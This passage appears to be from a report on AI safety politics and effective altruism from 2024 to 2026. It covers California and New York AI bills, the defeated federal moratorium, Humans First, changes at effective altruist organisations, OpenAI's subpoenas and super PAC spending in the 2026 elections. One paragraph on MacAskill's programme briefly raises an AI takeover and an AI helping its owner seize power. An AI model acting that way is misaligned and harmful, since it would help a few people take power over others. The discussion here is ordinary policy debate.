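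Besides its three sponsors, the bill had the support of Hinton, Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Elon Musk. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress also opposed it, some of whom thought the federal government should regulate the dangers instead. Academics such as Fei-Fei Li of Stanford feared that it would discourage companies from releasing open models, since a developer might be liable for what other people did with them. Anthropic asked for changes, got several, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

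The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, and the Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 in August. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, though smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed the same strict standards whether or not anyone used a model for risky purposes. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he asked Li and other experts to advise him on a better approach.

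Wiener and many safety advocates blamed the veto on industry lobbying and false claims, such as the claim that the bill would send ordinary programmers to prison. They doubted Newsom's explanation, because a law covering small models too would have burdened many more companies. Opponents put much of the blame on the bill's drafting. Early versions included a new state agency and the threat of a perjury charge for false safety statements, and Wiener removed both only in August, after start-ups and academics had spent months organising against the bill.

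The bill's large majorities count against the view that safety advocates cannot build coalitions. Leicht's point about voters explains the veto better. Polls showed support for the bill, although critics disputed their wording. Even so, Newsom had little reason to think he would lose an election over a veto. The Assembly vote was also six short of the two-thirds needed to override him, and California's legislature had not overridden a governor in more than 40 years. Opponents also exploited the suspicion Ngo described. Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation had co-sponsored the bill, had co-founded a company that tested AI systems. When opponents learned of this, they accused him of using the bill to create a market for its services, and he gave up his shares.

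### The defeat of the federal moratorium

The next large fight was in Congress. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill containing the ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Supporters argued that companies could not follow 50 different sets of rules. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure, so states would have to choose between the money and their laws.

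Forty state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors, unions and musicians opposed the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law protecting singers from AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and abandoned it a day later. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

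The margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz himself voted for removal once his compromise had failed, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Still, the vote was the biggest federal victory that safety advocates had shared in, though others were mostly responsible for it. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, Leicht credited popular opposition voiced by Blackburn and the broadcaster Steve Bannon. He thought it persuaded senators because nobody could trace it to a safety group. The episode also supports Miller's belief that conservatives will listen, though the arguments that moved them were mostly about children, artists and states' rights.

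### The state laws that passed

Leicht had advised safety advocates in February 2025 not to prepare for another fight like the one over SB 1047. Wiener went ahead with SB 53 anyway, but he had learned from the veto of SB 1047. He drew on a report by Newsom's experts, kept mainly the earlier bill's disclosure rules, and left out its audits, shutdown requirement and duty to take reasonable care. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

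New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had worked in the technology industry, wrote it with Senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after the legislature agreed to bring it close to California's law. But it gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. In 2026 Illinois passed a law on audits, one of the ideas that SB 53 had dropped.

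These laws are the best evidence against the claim that the movement misjudges politics. After a defeat, its allies found out what a governor would accept and proposed that instead. By 2026 a Democrat and a Republican in Congress had put a federal version of the strongest state laws into a draft bill. But Democrats governed all three states, and by that autumn Congress had still not passed a comparable law. These successes therefore don't refute the criticism that safety advocates have too little support among Republicans.

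### Humans First

Safety groups had tried to build that support by helping create a populist campaign. Joe Allen, an editor on Bannon's programme *War Room*, worried about transhumanism among technologists and thought many conservatives would too. He did not expect AI to destroy humanity, but he saw some overlap between his concerns and those of people who did. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, he began discussing a new group with Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang of the Center for AI Safety in summer 2025. In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague incorporated what became Humans First, and the center lent it money to start.

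Humans First opened in March as a non-partisan movement with a left wing and a right wing. Amy Kremer, who ran the right wing, was an early organiser of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of 2009, and had helped arrange the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. In April, Humans First became a purely conservative group under Kremer, and the left wing began to form a separate organisation. "In theory, it was a great idea," Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026), but she said the two sides operated too differently. Allen, who had wanted a movement outside the parties, left the group.

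In May more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon and Kremer, asked him in a letter to have the government test and approve the most powerful AI models before companies release them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that most people in the White House wanted the opposite. The request went further than anything in SB 53, and Trump could not easily dismiss the signers as Democrats.

Critics on the right called the group a fake. Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, described it in March as a front for effective altruists. He wrote that the split in April merely turned one disguised organisation into two with the same donors and aims. He also pointed out that the Center for AI Safety had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. Kremer replied that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz and that she did not know who he was.

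The group's origins are well documented. Staff of a center that effective altruist money had supported set it up and financed its start with a loan, which it had not repaid by August. Kremer has declined to say how large the loan is. There is much less evidence for Schachtel's further claim that left-wing donors write the group's message. Kremer and her advisers are long-standing Trump supporters with views of their own. Transformer, which reported the loan, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

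On 18 July Humans First held a national day of protest against data centres. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026), relying on a Fox News review, reported thin crowds and the involvement of the Illinois Green Party. The party's involvement is less suspicious than it sounds, because Humans First had invited local groups to sign up as hosts. In Kenilworth, New Jersey, more than 30 people protested in heavy rain and wildfire smoke. Some were Republicans, some were Democrats and some were neither. They wanted to stop a data centre from opening in their town, and most knew little about Humans First beyond its name.

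Leicht had predicted much of this in September 2025. He wrote that if safety groups helped build a popular movement, opponents would trace the funding and then dismiss even genuine public concern as artificial. He also expected such a movement to drift towards whatever angered its members most. He argued that safety advocates need to change their demands as the technology changes, and that they have no simple measure of progress, comparable to the number of road deaths, to keep supporters focused. The campaign fits his description, since it began with dangerous AI and was soon protesting about buildings, but the letter to Trump shows that it still had its original purpose.

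### Alliances, candidates and expertise

Many safety advocates still want a broad alliance. Unions, churches, conservative family groups and Progressive Democrats of America endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute. The institute also launched an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states, according to its *Statement of shared principles on AI* (2026). Transformer has argued that campaigners should lead with jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance, because people already worry about these and they connect with the larger fear of losing control to AI. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, arguing that no policy that could pass today would be strong enough, so a mass movement must first make a pause politically thinkable.

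Such an alliance is hard to hold together. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found little in common between striking screenwriters, people who live near data centres and researchers who write about superhuman machines. They can all oppose the same bill without agreeing on what should replace it.

In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, tested this with their draft Great American AI Act. It would have set national safety rules and given more money to the federal body that tests AI models, in exchange for overriding many state laws on AI development. In October 2025 Leicht had urged safety advocates to make roughly this trade with the technology industry's allies on the right. A week later, in *The Devil You Know*, he complained that some people on each side thought they could win without the other.

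The leading safety groups rejected the draft, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht, who liked the draft, explained their decision in *The Flood*. They expected to get better terms later, as the public grew more worried and more states passed laws. They had also defeated the moratorium in 2025 together with unions, child-safety groups and populists. Most of these allies would never give up state laws in exchange for rules about extreme risks, which made it harder for the safety groups to accept a compromise in 2026. Waiting may be the better choice if public concern keeps growing, but anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years has less time to wait.

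Others would rather elect sympathetic politicians. Brennan recommends giving directly to candidates, who pay less for advertising than outside groups do and can spend the money according to one plan. The law limits each donor to $7,000 per federal candidate over a primary and a general election, so Moskovitz can give a candidate no more than any other citizen can. One reader objected that Brennan never compared such donations with donations for malaria nets or to AI safety charities.

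Brennan recommended two candidates for Congress, Wiener and Bores, to donors who care about AI. Bores lost his primary in New York in 2026, although by Leicht's account supporters of AI safety had backed him with $19 million. Every candidate on Brennan's main list was a Democrat, a pattern Miller complains about. Some groups have begun to spend on Republicans too, and the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* names Josh Hawley and Tom Cotton among the beneficiaries.

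Leicht argued for keeping expert advocacy separate from protest. In 2025 he praised Encode, which works on specific bills, as a better model than a general AI safety movement. By 2026 he also wanted many independent political organisations with different views, because employees of AI companies were about to become very rich and would want to spend money on politics. A hawkish Republican, a pro-technology moderate and a left-wing populist could then each find safety advocates with views close to their own, and opponents would have no single target. But Schachtel had already described the two halves of Humans First as one donor network in different guises. A dozen groups funded by employees of the same few companies would face the same charge, and they would need to disagree with one another in public to rebut it.

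## 2023–2026: whether AI safety still belongs to effective altruism

Many people in AI safety had stopped calling themselves effective altruists well before Leicht proposed dividing the field's politics among many independent groups. The name reminded outsiders of Bankman-Fried, and also of giving pledges, veganism and the far future, which a Senate aide worried about cyberattacks didn't need to discuss. Effective altruists who worked on poverty or farmed animals complained that the community became less useful to them as AI took up more of its conferences and career advice.

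Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, argued in spring 2026 that the FTX collapse had sped up two older trends. The first was that AI safety organisations were hiring ordinary professionals who could do their jobs without sharing the movement's philosophy, and the second was that effective altruists were coming to agree that AI mattered more than any other cause. Rethink Priorities' surveys support the second point. In 2019 global poverty was still the most popular single cause, but its support had been falling since 2015 while support for work on AI rose. When respondents had to choose among broad areas, about four in ten chose the long-term future, more than chose any other area.

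### 80,000 Hours and the student groups

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but continued to research careers in many other causes until March 2025, when it largely stopped. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* explains that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, that laws and norms about it were still unsettled, and that the organisation had too few staff to cover AI properly alongside other causes. It kept its old articles online and continued to list other jobs, though more selectively. It acknowledged that other causes would become more neglected and that its new strategy might not succeed.

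Some readers feared that 80,000 Hours would lose a decade's worth of trust if AI progress stalled, and one suggested a separate organisation for AI careers. Jess Binksmith, replying for 80,000 Hours, hoped the explicit focus would make its views clearer to users, and said the organisation would still count animals when judging impact. Clarity is a good reason for the change, since an adviser that has considered one problem the most pressing for nine years should say so. But a student who wanted to work on malaria now had to look elsewhere, and 80,000 Hours recommended smaller services such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

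A similar change has happened at universities. Students at Harvard, MIT and Stanford have run AI safety groups separate from their EA groups since about 2022, and some EA groups elsewhere have become AI safety or "AI security" programmes. The evidence for how common this is comes mostly from organisers' anecdotes.

### How far attention and money have moved

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has published figures for EA Global, its main conference series. According to Zachary Robinson, a third of the main-stage content in 2023 concerned matters common to every cause, such as career skills. The rest was divided as follows:

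| Cause | Share of cause-specific content |
|---|---|
| Existential risk | 64% |
| Global health and development | 21% |
| Animal welfare | 15% |

Robinson gave several explanations in August 2024. CEA's staff favoured work on existential risk, and most of its money came from an Open Philanthropy team devoted to global catastrophes. He thought it would probably be wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animals. CEA also deferred to senior figures in the movement. He worried that this could become circular, because a survey of those people might justify more emphasis on existential risk, which would then influence who was invited to their next meeting.

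Funding has shifted less one-sidedly. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety is growing faster than GiveWell's grants, but both are rising quickly. When a reader of Reardon's post claimed that funding for other causes had "dried up", another replied that Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, had directed $140 million in 2024, up from $25 million in 2022. The movement's Animal Welfare Fund had raised more than $10 million in a year and was aiming for $20 million.

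The first reader admitted overstating the point but maintained that individuals had far fewer fellowships and small grants to apply for than five years earlier. The reader cited the Forethought Foundation, which used to bring doctoral students from many fields to Oxford for a month to study how best to use the world's resources. Its successor, Forethought, concentrates on the transition to superhuman AI and relies mainly on its own staff. Large poverty charities can therefore prosper even as people working on poverty get less and less from belonging to the movement.

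### Open Philanthropy's new name

Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its published reasons are more mundane than a retreat from the EA label, though the change can look like one because others were dropping the label at the time. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that outsiders equated Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, although it now worked with many other donors. For example, a dozen partners had put more than $125 million into its fund against lead poisoning. People also confused it with better-known organisations. The word "open" had partly referred to an early habit of publishing notes from nearly every conversation with experts, which the staff had given up as the organisation grew.

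A naming agency suggested "Coefficient", with "co" standing for collaboration and "efficient" for cost-effectiveness. The announcement does not mention effective altruism. The funder may have left it out deliberately, since some of the donors it hoped to attract might dislike the association, but the old name had not mentioned the movement either. The funder still chooses causes in the same way and still funds the movement. An Associated Press interview with Tuna in The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the effective altruism community among the causes the funder has supported.

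### Anthropic and the label

Anthropic is a harder case because its leaders have been asked directly. In March 2025 *Wired* published remarks by Daniela Amodei and Amanda Askell, an early employee, that many effective altruists found hard to believe. The table compares these remarks and Dario Amodei's position with ties that members of the movement pointed out or that earlier records show.

| Person | Position on effective altruism | Recorded ties |
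|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Says he is not part of it | 43rd person to sign Giving What We Can's pledge; wrote a guest post for GiveWell; advised Open Philanthropy |
| Daniela Amodei | "I'm not the expert"; called the name "a bit of an outdated term" | Married to Karnofsky; their 2017 wedding page said both were "excited about effective altruism" |
| Amanda Askell | Has met effective altruists at Anthropic, but "it's not a theme of the organization" | 67th person to sign the pledge; formerly married to MacAskill |

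Anthropic has its own ties to effective altruism. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried were early investors. In 2025 Robinson and a former managing director of GiveWell sat on the trust that helps choose the company's board. Karnofsky joined the staff that January to work on safety strategy. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic had not announced his hiring; he had only updated his LinkedIn profile.

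Anthropic has a reasonable case for keeping its distance from effective altruism. A company whose customers and staff hold varied views has no duty to adopt a philosophical label, and people can sign a giving pledge in their twenties and later change their minds. Some of Anthropic's harshest critics are effective altruists, so calling it an EA company would also mislead people. An employee who identifies with the movement wrote on the Forum that Anthropic was far closer to effective altruism than almost any other large company, but much less close than organisations set up to promote it. He also thought it was very hard to come across well when a journalist was looking for the most damaging quotation. Distance may suit effective altruists as well, since they can't control what the company does.

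Those points justify declining the label, but not implying that one hardly knows the movement. Someone who reads that Anthropic's president is no expert on effective altruism and that she considers the term outdated will not guess that her husband helped found two of the movement's main institutions. Several Forum users thought the evasion had also backfired. They argued that because the ties were easy to look up, denying them made effective altruism seem shameful and Anthropic seem untrustworthy, when the company was asking the public to believe its reports about dangerous technology. Others thought it unfair to quote a wedding page against someone's remarks to the press.

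Daniela Amodei gave a better answer in a later interview, comparing her position to agreeing with parts of a political ideology without belonging to the party. That describes the known facts fairly well.

Money makes it harder to describe the relationship neutrally. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* adds that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026) quotes or paraphrases a former employee who recalls that Anthropic asked him in a job interview whether he would give two-thirds of his shares to charity. He agreed, unsure whether the offer depended on his answer, but resigned before receiving any shares. Stock scorns the arrangement and suspects that utilitarians will find altruistic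 reasons to buy themselves luxuries.

A commenter had already raised a more practical worry in 2025, when others were guessing that sympathetic shareholders might hold $5 billion to $30 billion of Anthropic stock. Members of a movement that expects that much money from its allies may go easy on Anthropic, criticise OpenAI more harshly, or favour laws that suit their future donors. Outsiders may discount what the movement says about Anthropic even if nobody behaves corruptly. The commenter suggested keeping donors with Anthropic shares out of decisions about grants. Anthropic's value has since risen from about $60 billion in early 2025 to more than $1 trillion, so the conflict of interest is now much larger.

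### Letting effective altruism fade, or going back

Some people think effective altruism did its job by noticing the danger from AI early, and that a much larger field can now take over without the philosophy. Voters can object to being killed by AI without accepting Singer's argument about drowning children, and a campaign that requires people to agree on more will recruit fewer of them. One reader of Reardon's post doubted that the movement could be rebuilt, because it had grown out of a particular group of people at a particular time.

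Others want the movement to return to global poverty and animal welfare. The essay *The sad decline of effective altruism*, by one of the first people to take Giving What We Can's pledge, describes the original movement as two simple ideas: people in rich countries should give to the poorest, and some charities do far more good than others. It complains that longtermism repackaged older work on existential risk and that a research foundation devoted to it spent millions without finding one promising new thing to do. It argues that GiveWell is perhaps the only part of the movement that has not declined.

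That history leaves out how early the movement's founders encountered the arguments about AI. The complaint about longtermism is stronger, but people can worry about AI without being longtermists. The essay's case for returning to work on poverty therefore depends on its author's doubts about AGI, which many effective altruists do not share.

### MacAskill's third way

MacAskill rejected both courses in "Effective altruism in the age of AGI", which he posted on the Forum in October 2025. He wanted effective altruists to make the whole transition to AGI go well, while continuing their work on global health and animals. Besides preventing an AI takeover, they would ask whether AI systems can suffer, how to stop a few people from using AI to seize power, how AI could improve public reasoning, and who should own resources in space. Hardly anyone works on such questions and they have no established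 fields, so he thought they suited people used to strange problems and willing to change their minds. He also urged effective altruists to worry less about public relations.

*The sad decline of effective altruism* calls MacAskill's programme mostly AI safety under a new name, and finds the rest odd. It sees little reason to hurry to write laws for outer space if we can build an AGI that is wiser than people and well disposed towards them, since the AGI could write better ones. The programme's answer is that solving alignment would not solve every problem, because an AI that faithfully obeys its owner could still help that owner stage a coup, and whoever controls the first such systems may not ask them for fair laws. It is less clear that a movement of a few thousand people can make progress on all these problems at once.

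### The "principles-first" policy

CEA has committed to promoting a way of thinking rather than a cause. Robinson named four principles: helping more individuals matters more than helping fewer, people should seek the truth rather than defend their existing views, help should go where the need is greatest, and limited resources force choices. In *Stewardship* (Robinson and Howie, 2025), CEA ruled out closing, breaking up, renaming itself or becoming an AI organisation. It had put growth aside in 2024 and now intended to pursue it again.

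Robinson argued that a community built on principles can move to a new problem when the facts change, as effective altruists did when they took up pandemics and AI. He added that it brings together people who would not otherwise meet. AI safety advocates, for instance, have asked animal campaigners how they persuaded companies to adopt voluntary standards. His best example was his own career. A friend had tried for years to interest him in AI safety, which he regarded as the delusion of privileged men in technology. He changed his mind only after working at Open Philanthropy and talking to people who shared his concern for the poor and for animals.

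He granted that a shared community has costs, since a scandal in AI safety can hurt chicken welfare campaigners and a group focused on one cause can build deeper expertise. A Forum critic called "principles-first" a new label for what CEA had always done, and pointed out that its list of principles omitted honesty and integrity so soon after FTX. The policy is also hard to reconcile with CEA's funding, because CEA will have trouble giving other causes equal attention as long as most of its money comes from a team concerned with catastrophes. Robinson said he wanted a wider range of donors.

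### "The soul of EA is in trouble" and the call for a revival

In his 2025 essay "The soul of EA is in trouble", Reardon warned that people who set out to do the most good could end up pursuing AI influence for its own sake. Organisations were taking up respectable, lower-stakes questions to gain credibility that they hoped to use later to reduce existential risk. He had met graduates of an introductory AI safety course who seemed unaware that anyone feared extinction. He proposed that people in AI safety keep comparing their projects with the suffering on factory farms and explain why their work mattered more.

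A reader described how the drift might happen. An organisation hires outsiders for their connections, they change its culture a little, and the staff who cared most about the original purpose leave. After a few rounds of this, the organisation has the influence it wanted but no longer wants to use it as planned. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied that people have always needed some intermediate goal, because "the good" is too distant to plan around. That is true of any charity, including one that measures its work in malaria nets, but Reardon's worry is about organisations that stop checking whether the goal still serves its purpose. 80,000 Hours has promised to look for signs that its plan is failing, but it has set a fairly high threshold for changing course.

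In 2026 Reardon started a project to revive local groups where people could argue about ethics and evidence from scratch. He compared the moment to 2022, with Anthropic replacing FTX as the source of money and excitement. He thought effective altruists should say openly what they believed, and he would judge the groups by how well members challenged him rather than by how many took jobs at approved organisations.

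One reader pointed out that it is hard to run a programme for a likely audience in which half consider AI the most important thing happening and half consider it overhyped. Reardon replied that effective altruism should be where people form such opinions. The reader who had complained about fellowships said that many members outside AI agree that it is the most important issue, but have already spent years training for other work, often because the movement advised it. A malaria researcher who can attend only two conferences a year, the reader argued, will learn more from other malaria researchers.

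Reardon largely agreed. He thought effective altruism was mainly useful for deciding what to specialise in and for staying motivated afterwards. On that view, its most important audience is people who have not yet chosen a career. 80,000 Hours, long one of their main guides, now focuses on getting them to work on AI.

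## 2025–2026: company money and legal pressure against AI safety groups

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, treated effective altruism and AI safety as a single lobby, while effective altruists themselves debated whether AI safety still belonged to them. On 14 October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was trying to bend the industry's rules to its own advantage. He also held the company "principally responsible" for a rush of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025).

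Sacks was responding to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

Regulation can favour rich companies, which can afford lawyers that start-ups cannot, but the main duties in California's SB 53 fall on the largest developers, including Anthropic, and don't apply to most start-ups. Legislators, not Anthropic, wrote the state bills, and the company gave SB 1047 only qualified support. Its motive is harder to judge, because a company might endorse the same law out of fear of AI or of its competitors.

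### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November Sacks wrote that Americans distrusted AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex", financed by effective altruist billionaires, had spent $1 billion to frighten them. He had made similar complaints during that year's fight over the federal moratorium, and the LessWrong post *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode* dismissed them as "Obvious Nonsense".

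According to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Sacks cited work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the culture of the technology industry. She had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of AI or a moratorium, and traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin. She estimated that these donors had together given more than $1 billion to study or reduce existential risk from AI. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

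The sum is believable, since Coefficient Giving's own figures for AI safety total $519 million for 2024 and 2025 alone. But much of this money pays for technical research, and only the part spent on persuading the public could have changed public opinion. The poll does not show that any of it did, because China and the United States differ in many other ways, including what their newspapers are allowed to print. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the billionaires talk about extinction. If the donors' money had changed public opinion, extinction should be more prominent among the public's worries.

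Weiss-Blatt considers the groups a top-down movement, but Adelstein thinks they are too fragmented to be one. Shared donors make the groups less independent than one might assume from their number, but do not prove that anyone directs them. Sacks had left his post by September 2026, when the administration began attacking effective altruism by name.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI also suspected that someone was paying its critics. Elon Musk was suing the company over its plan to restructure as a for-profit business, and OpenAI used the case to demand documents from outside groups.

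In early August 2025 a sheriff's deputy interrupted dinner at the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which was then campaigning for SB 53. Krietzberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* that OpenAI served two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and one to Calvin. OpenAI wanted documents about any part Musk had in founding Encode, and any messages between Encode, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. According to Zvi's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin said no such documents existed. He waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 before telling the story, to avoid distracting from the bill.

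OpenAI demanded that The Midas Project, a small non-profit that monitors AI companies, hand over all its communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Tyler Johnston, who runs the group, said that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". NBC News counted at least seven non-profits that had received subpoenas by October. One was the San Francisco Foundation, which had led a petition asking California's attorney general to block OpenAI's restructuring.

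Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas routine fact-finding and said that companies normally use a sheriff to deliver them. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, saying it had only commented on how to fit the bill to other standards.

OpenAI had some reason to ask Encode about Musk. *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* explains that Encode had filed a brief on his side of the lawsuit, though many of the other groups had not. But OpenAI could have asked who funded these groups without demanding their conversations with lawmakers and reporters. Requests this broad gave the recipients a fair reason to suspect intimidation, whatever the company intended.

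Johnston avoided handing over everything, at least for a time, but *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that every insurer he approached for legal cover then refused him, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. He called this "another way of constraining speech". OpenAI completed its restructuring that October.

### Two networks of political committees

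Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded the super PAC Leading the Future in August 2025. They modelled it on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which tracks the group's money, describes the group's main aim as a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. Its affiliate Think Big supports Democrats, and another affiliate, American Mission, supports Republicans. A non-profit affiliate, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and does not have to name its donors.

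The network publicly claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026), and more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Those totals include affiliated groups, some of which do not report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The main committee's filings show receipts of $50.3 million in 2025 and $25.2 million in the first quarter of 2026. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) attributes $25 million of the first-quarter amount to Andreessen and Horowitz's firm and the rest to bank interest.

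Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, helped found Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Like Leading the Future, it has one super PAC for each party and a non-profit parent, which is called Public First Action. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million later. Anthropic (2026) says neither gift may be used to influence any candidate's election, although many people assumed the money would pay for election advertisements. Some Anthropic staff gave directly to the super PACs. Dario Amodei contributed $1 million, and Jan Leike, who had quit OpenAI in 2024, contributed $500,000.

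The filings in the table come from Citation Needed's page on Leading the Future, Citation Needed's *Public First* and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). An independent expenditure is money spent for or against a named candidate without coordination with any campaign.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised, by the network's own account | over $140 million by April 2026 | over $80 million by June 2026 |
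| Raised by super PACs, in FEC filings | $80.8 million | $20.7 million by its Democratic committee alone, to 30 September |
| Independent expenditures, in FEC filings | $37.3 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races, to late October |
| Total spending reported after the election | at least $54 million | over $63 million, by its own count |

The larger spending totals probably include issue campaigns and gifts to other committees, which the FEC does not count as independent expenditures.

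### Alex Bores's primary

Bores, the state assemblyman behind New York's RAISE Act, ran in 2026 for the Manhattan House seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. Leading the Future had opposed his original bill and accepted the milder version that became law, but it still campaigned against him. He is the only candidate it has reported spending money against. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* compares this campaign with Fairshake's in 2024 against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Fairshake spent more than $40 million, Brown lost, and other politicians saw the risk of opposing the industry.

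Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with immigration enforcement contracts, and for taking donations from its employees. They also criticised the help he was getting from rival political committees. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, report that Bores said he had left Palantir because of its immigration work, and that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was among Leading the Future's funders. The district is one of the most Democratic in the country, so a link to deportations was more likely to cost Bores votes than his support for an AI safety law.

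| Source of money | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Against Bores | $8.2 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | For Bores | $15.0 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people with ties to effective altruism and AI safety | For Bores | $2.5 million |
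| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | For Micah Lasher | at least $10 million |

Committees on Bores's side spent about two and a half times as much as Leading the Future. Larsen is an investor in Anthropic, and rivals cited such connections in calling Bores a pawn. Jack Schlossberg, another candidate, told Bores he was in "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores answered that the contest was between people who wanted to regulate the powerful and people who did not.

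Lasher won on 23 June with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. He had always been the favourite, having worked for both Nadler and Governor Hochul, who endorsed him. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chances rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote. The attacks may have helped Bores by making him better known, but his allies' money also helped, and the two effects are hard to separate. Bores did much better than Carrick Flynn had in 2022, though he already held office and had got a law passed.

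The result changed little about the district's position on AI, since Lasher had supported the RAISE Act. Carson said before the vote, "We win either way." In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either AI company. Leading the Future may still have frightened other politicians, but it also lost support over the campaign. On 30 June, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that $20 million of the $80 million had arrived in the previous ten days, which the organisers attributed to a backlash. Brockman cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, and the Democratic donor Ron Conway said he would not give again.

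### The November elections

Ten of the 17 congressional candidates that Public First backed won in November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The winners included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, the author of Colorado's AI law. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, with two still undecided at the time.

These success rates are poor measures of influence. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, some of whom had hardly any record on AI. Both networks also spent mostly on primaries. Shortly before the election, an analysis by The Intercept found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races (cited in HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

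Leading the Future did badly in the close races it entered. It spent $5.2 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Republicans it backed for House seats in Montana and North Carolina also lost. Democrats won widely that year, so AI was not necessarily the cause of these defeats. But *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that several winners had campaigned against data centres. One was Sherrod Brown, the former senator whom Fairshake had made an example of.

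Some of the Republicans Public First supported lost. It spent more than $850,000 supporting Scott Singer in Florida, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported in the primary. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group founded by Democratic organisers and backed by tech workers, spent more than $1 million against two candidates. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that both candidates lost.

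Winning candidates may also disappoint the donors who paid for their advertisements. Leading the Future spent over $2 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, and he then publicly supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed.

### How far the two sides are alike

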